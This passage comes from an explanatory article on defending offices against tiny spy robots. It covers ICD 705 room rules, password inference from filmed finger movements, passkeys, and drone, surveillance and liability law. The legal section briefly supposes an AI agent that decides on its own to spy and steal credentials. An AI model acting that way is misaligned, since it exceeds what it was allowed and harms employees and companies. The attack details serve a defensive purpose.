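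None of these measures works if somebody carries the robot inside in a pocket. Metal detectors that catch phones might well miss a one-gram robot, so security also depends on who gets into the room and whether anyone escorts them.

American intelligence agencies have a standard for rooms where people handle their most sensitive secrets, Intelligence Community Directive 705. Its rules address burglars, eavesdroppers and electronic leaks, and they vary in how well they would work against a robot:

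- The standard restricts phones and other personal electronics. This still works well, because it removes the devices that could receive the robot's video and makes a stray signal easier to notice.
- It discourages windows. This takes away an entrance, a view from outside and the sunlight that could recharge a robot on a windowsill.
- Walls must muffle speech so that people outside can't understand it. This does nothing against a microphone that is already in the room, although thick walls may weaken its radio signal.
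- Air ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches, about 620 square centimetres, need a barrier such as steel bars. The bars may be six inches apart, which stops a person but leaves plenty of room for a robot five centimetres long. A fine metal mesh would close this gap cheaply.

An ordinary company can't turn every office into such a room, but it can fit window screens and ban passwords on sticky notes.

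### Making a password harder to film

Orenbach and Wool, who used smart glasses to work out passwords from finger movements, say the best defence is to block the camera's view. They suggest tilting the phone towards the body so that the screen and fingers face upwards. They didn't test this systematically, and it makes more sense against a person sitting opposite than against a robot on the ceiling, which would have a direct view of the screen. However, their software did worse when the camera was 70 centimetres or more above the phone, because it was harder to see where the finger touched. Covering the typing hand with the other hand would probably protect against both kinds of observer.

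A privacy screen makes the display look dark from the side, but this doesn't help because the software tracks the user's fingers and works without a view of the display. Some phones switch on a privacy mode when the user starts to enter a password, which can make things worse by showing an attacker when to record.

Orenbach and Wool also recommend random passwords of 14 or more characters, because their guessing times jumped from under an hour to centuries at that length. But 14 characters is not a sharp boundary. The jump, a factor of more than a million, comes from comparing one 13-character password with one 14-character password. On Google's phone keyboard, these take 22 and 26 presses. An hour of guessing covers about four possible keys for each of the 22 presses, and at that rate four more presses would multiply the number of possible passwords by only 256. Something else about the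 14-character password, or the way people typed it, probably made it harder to follow.

A sensible precaution is therefore to use a password longer than 14 characters and let a password manager fill it in, so there is no typing to film. People who have to type can first press the key that switches keyboard layouts a few extra times. The software can't distinguish these presses from real ones. With about four possibilities for each press, six extra presses would make the attacker's list roughly 4,000 times longer.

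Two-factor login requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It protects the account even if the attacker knows the whole password, but if the employee uses the same password on another website without a second factor, the AI can log in there. A second factor also doesn't slow down offline guessing, which bypasses the login page.

A robot might also film the code. These codes usually change every 30 seconds, and a well-designed login page accepts each one only once, so the AI would need live video and would have to enter the code before the employee did. This wouldn't work against a physical security key, which shows no code.

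### Why filming a passkey login yields nothing reusable

With a passkey, the employee's device proves that it holds a secret without ever revealing it:

1. When the employee sets up the passkey, the device creates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and gives the website the other, the public key.
2. At each login, the website sends the device a new random number, known as a challenge.
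3. The device checks that the website's address matches the one it made the passkey for, so a fake login page gets nothing.
4. The employee unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, a face scan or the device's PIN.
5. The device combines the private key with the challenge and the address to calculate a signature, and sends only the signature.
6. The website uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

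In symbols, the last two steps are

signature = Sign(private key, challenge, address)

Verify(public key, challenge, address, signature) = yes or no

A robot watching a passkey login from a shelf would see a finger touch a sensor. Even if the attacker also recorded the signature, it would be valid only for that login's challenge, and the next login uses a different one. The passkey standard recommends challenges of at least 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a repeat is practically impossible.

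Passkeys also eliminate the password hash that the smart-glasses attack needs. A thief who breaks into the website finds only public keys, and no existing computer can come close to working out a private key from a public one.

The robot could still film the employee typing the device's PIN, which would help someone who then stole the device. Many websites accept a password or a recovery email as a fallback, so an attacker can use one of those instead. Malware can also copy the session cookie after the employee logs in.

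Orenbach and Wool point out that fingerprint and face logins also protect only the login, not anything else that people type. Employees still read contracts on a screen, write emails on a keyboard whose sounds a microphone can record, and talk to colleagues. If a company switched entirely to passkeys, a spy would have less reason to film keyboards and more reason to record conversations.

### What the law covers

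American and European drone rules apply even to machines that weigh one gram, but mainly outdoors. The United States exempts drones of up to 250 grams from registration only if people fly them for recreation, so the exemption doesn't cover spying. In the European Union, someone who flies a drone under 250 grams must register if it carries a camera or another sensor that can record personal data, unless the drone counts as a toy. Neither set of rules generally covers indoor flights, and neither covers walking robots.

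Surveillance laws cover insect-sized robots as well as larger devices. US federal law makes it a crime to secretly record a private conversation without the consent of at least one participant. It also bans making or selling devices designed mainly for that purpose. Silent video of someone typing a password usually falls outside this law, though state privacy or trespass laws may apply. Using the stolen password to log in is a separate crime under computer-misuse laws in both the US and Europe.

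The law also limits what a defender may do. The American cybersecurity agency CISA advises organisations to consult a lawyer before they use drone-detection equipment, because using some systems may break federal law. A private company in the United States can't legally jam a robot's radio, even in its own office.

An AI agent can't be prosecuted or sued, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. If a person told the agent to spy, that person is liable much as if they had used any other tool. Liability is harder to assign when the agent decides to spy without being asked. The American recording law applies only to intentional acts, so possibly neither the user nor the developer has broken it. The victim could still sue either of them for carelessness, and would probably have a stronger case if the agent had tried something similar before.

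A new European directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. But it covers harm such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so a company couldn't use it to claim for a trade secret lost to a spy robot.
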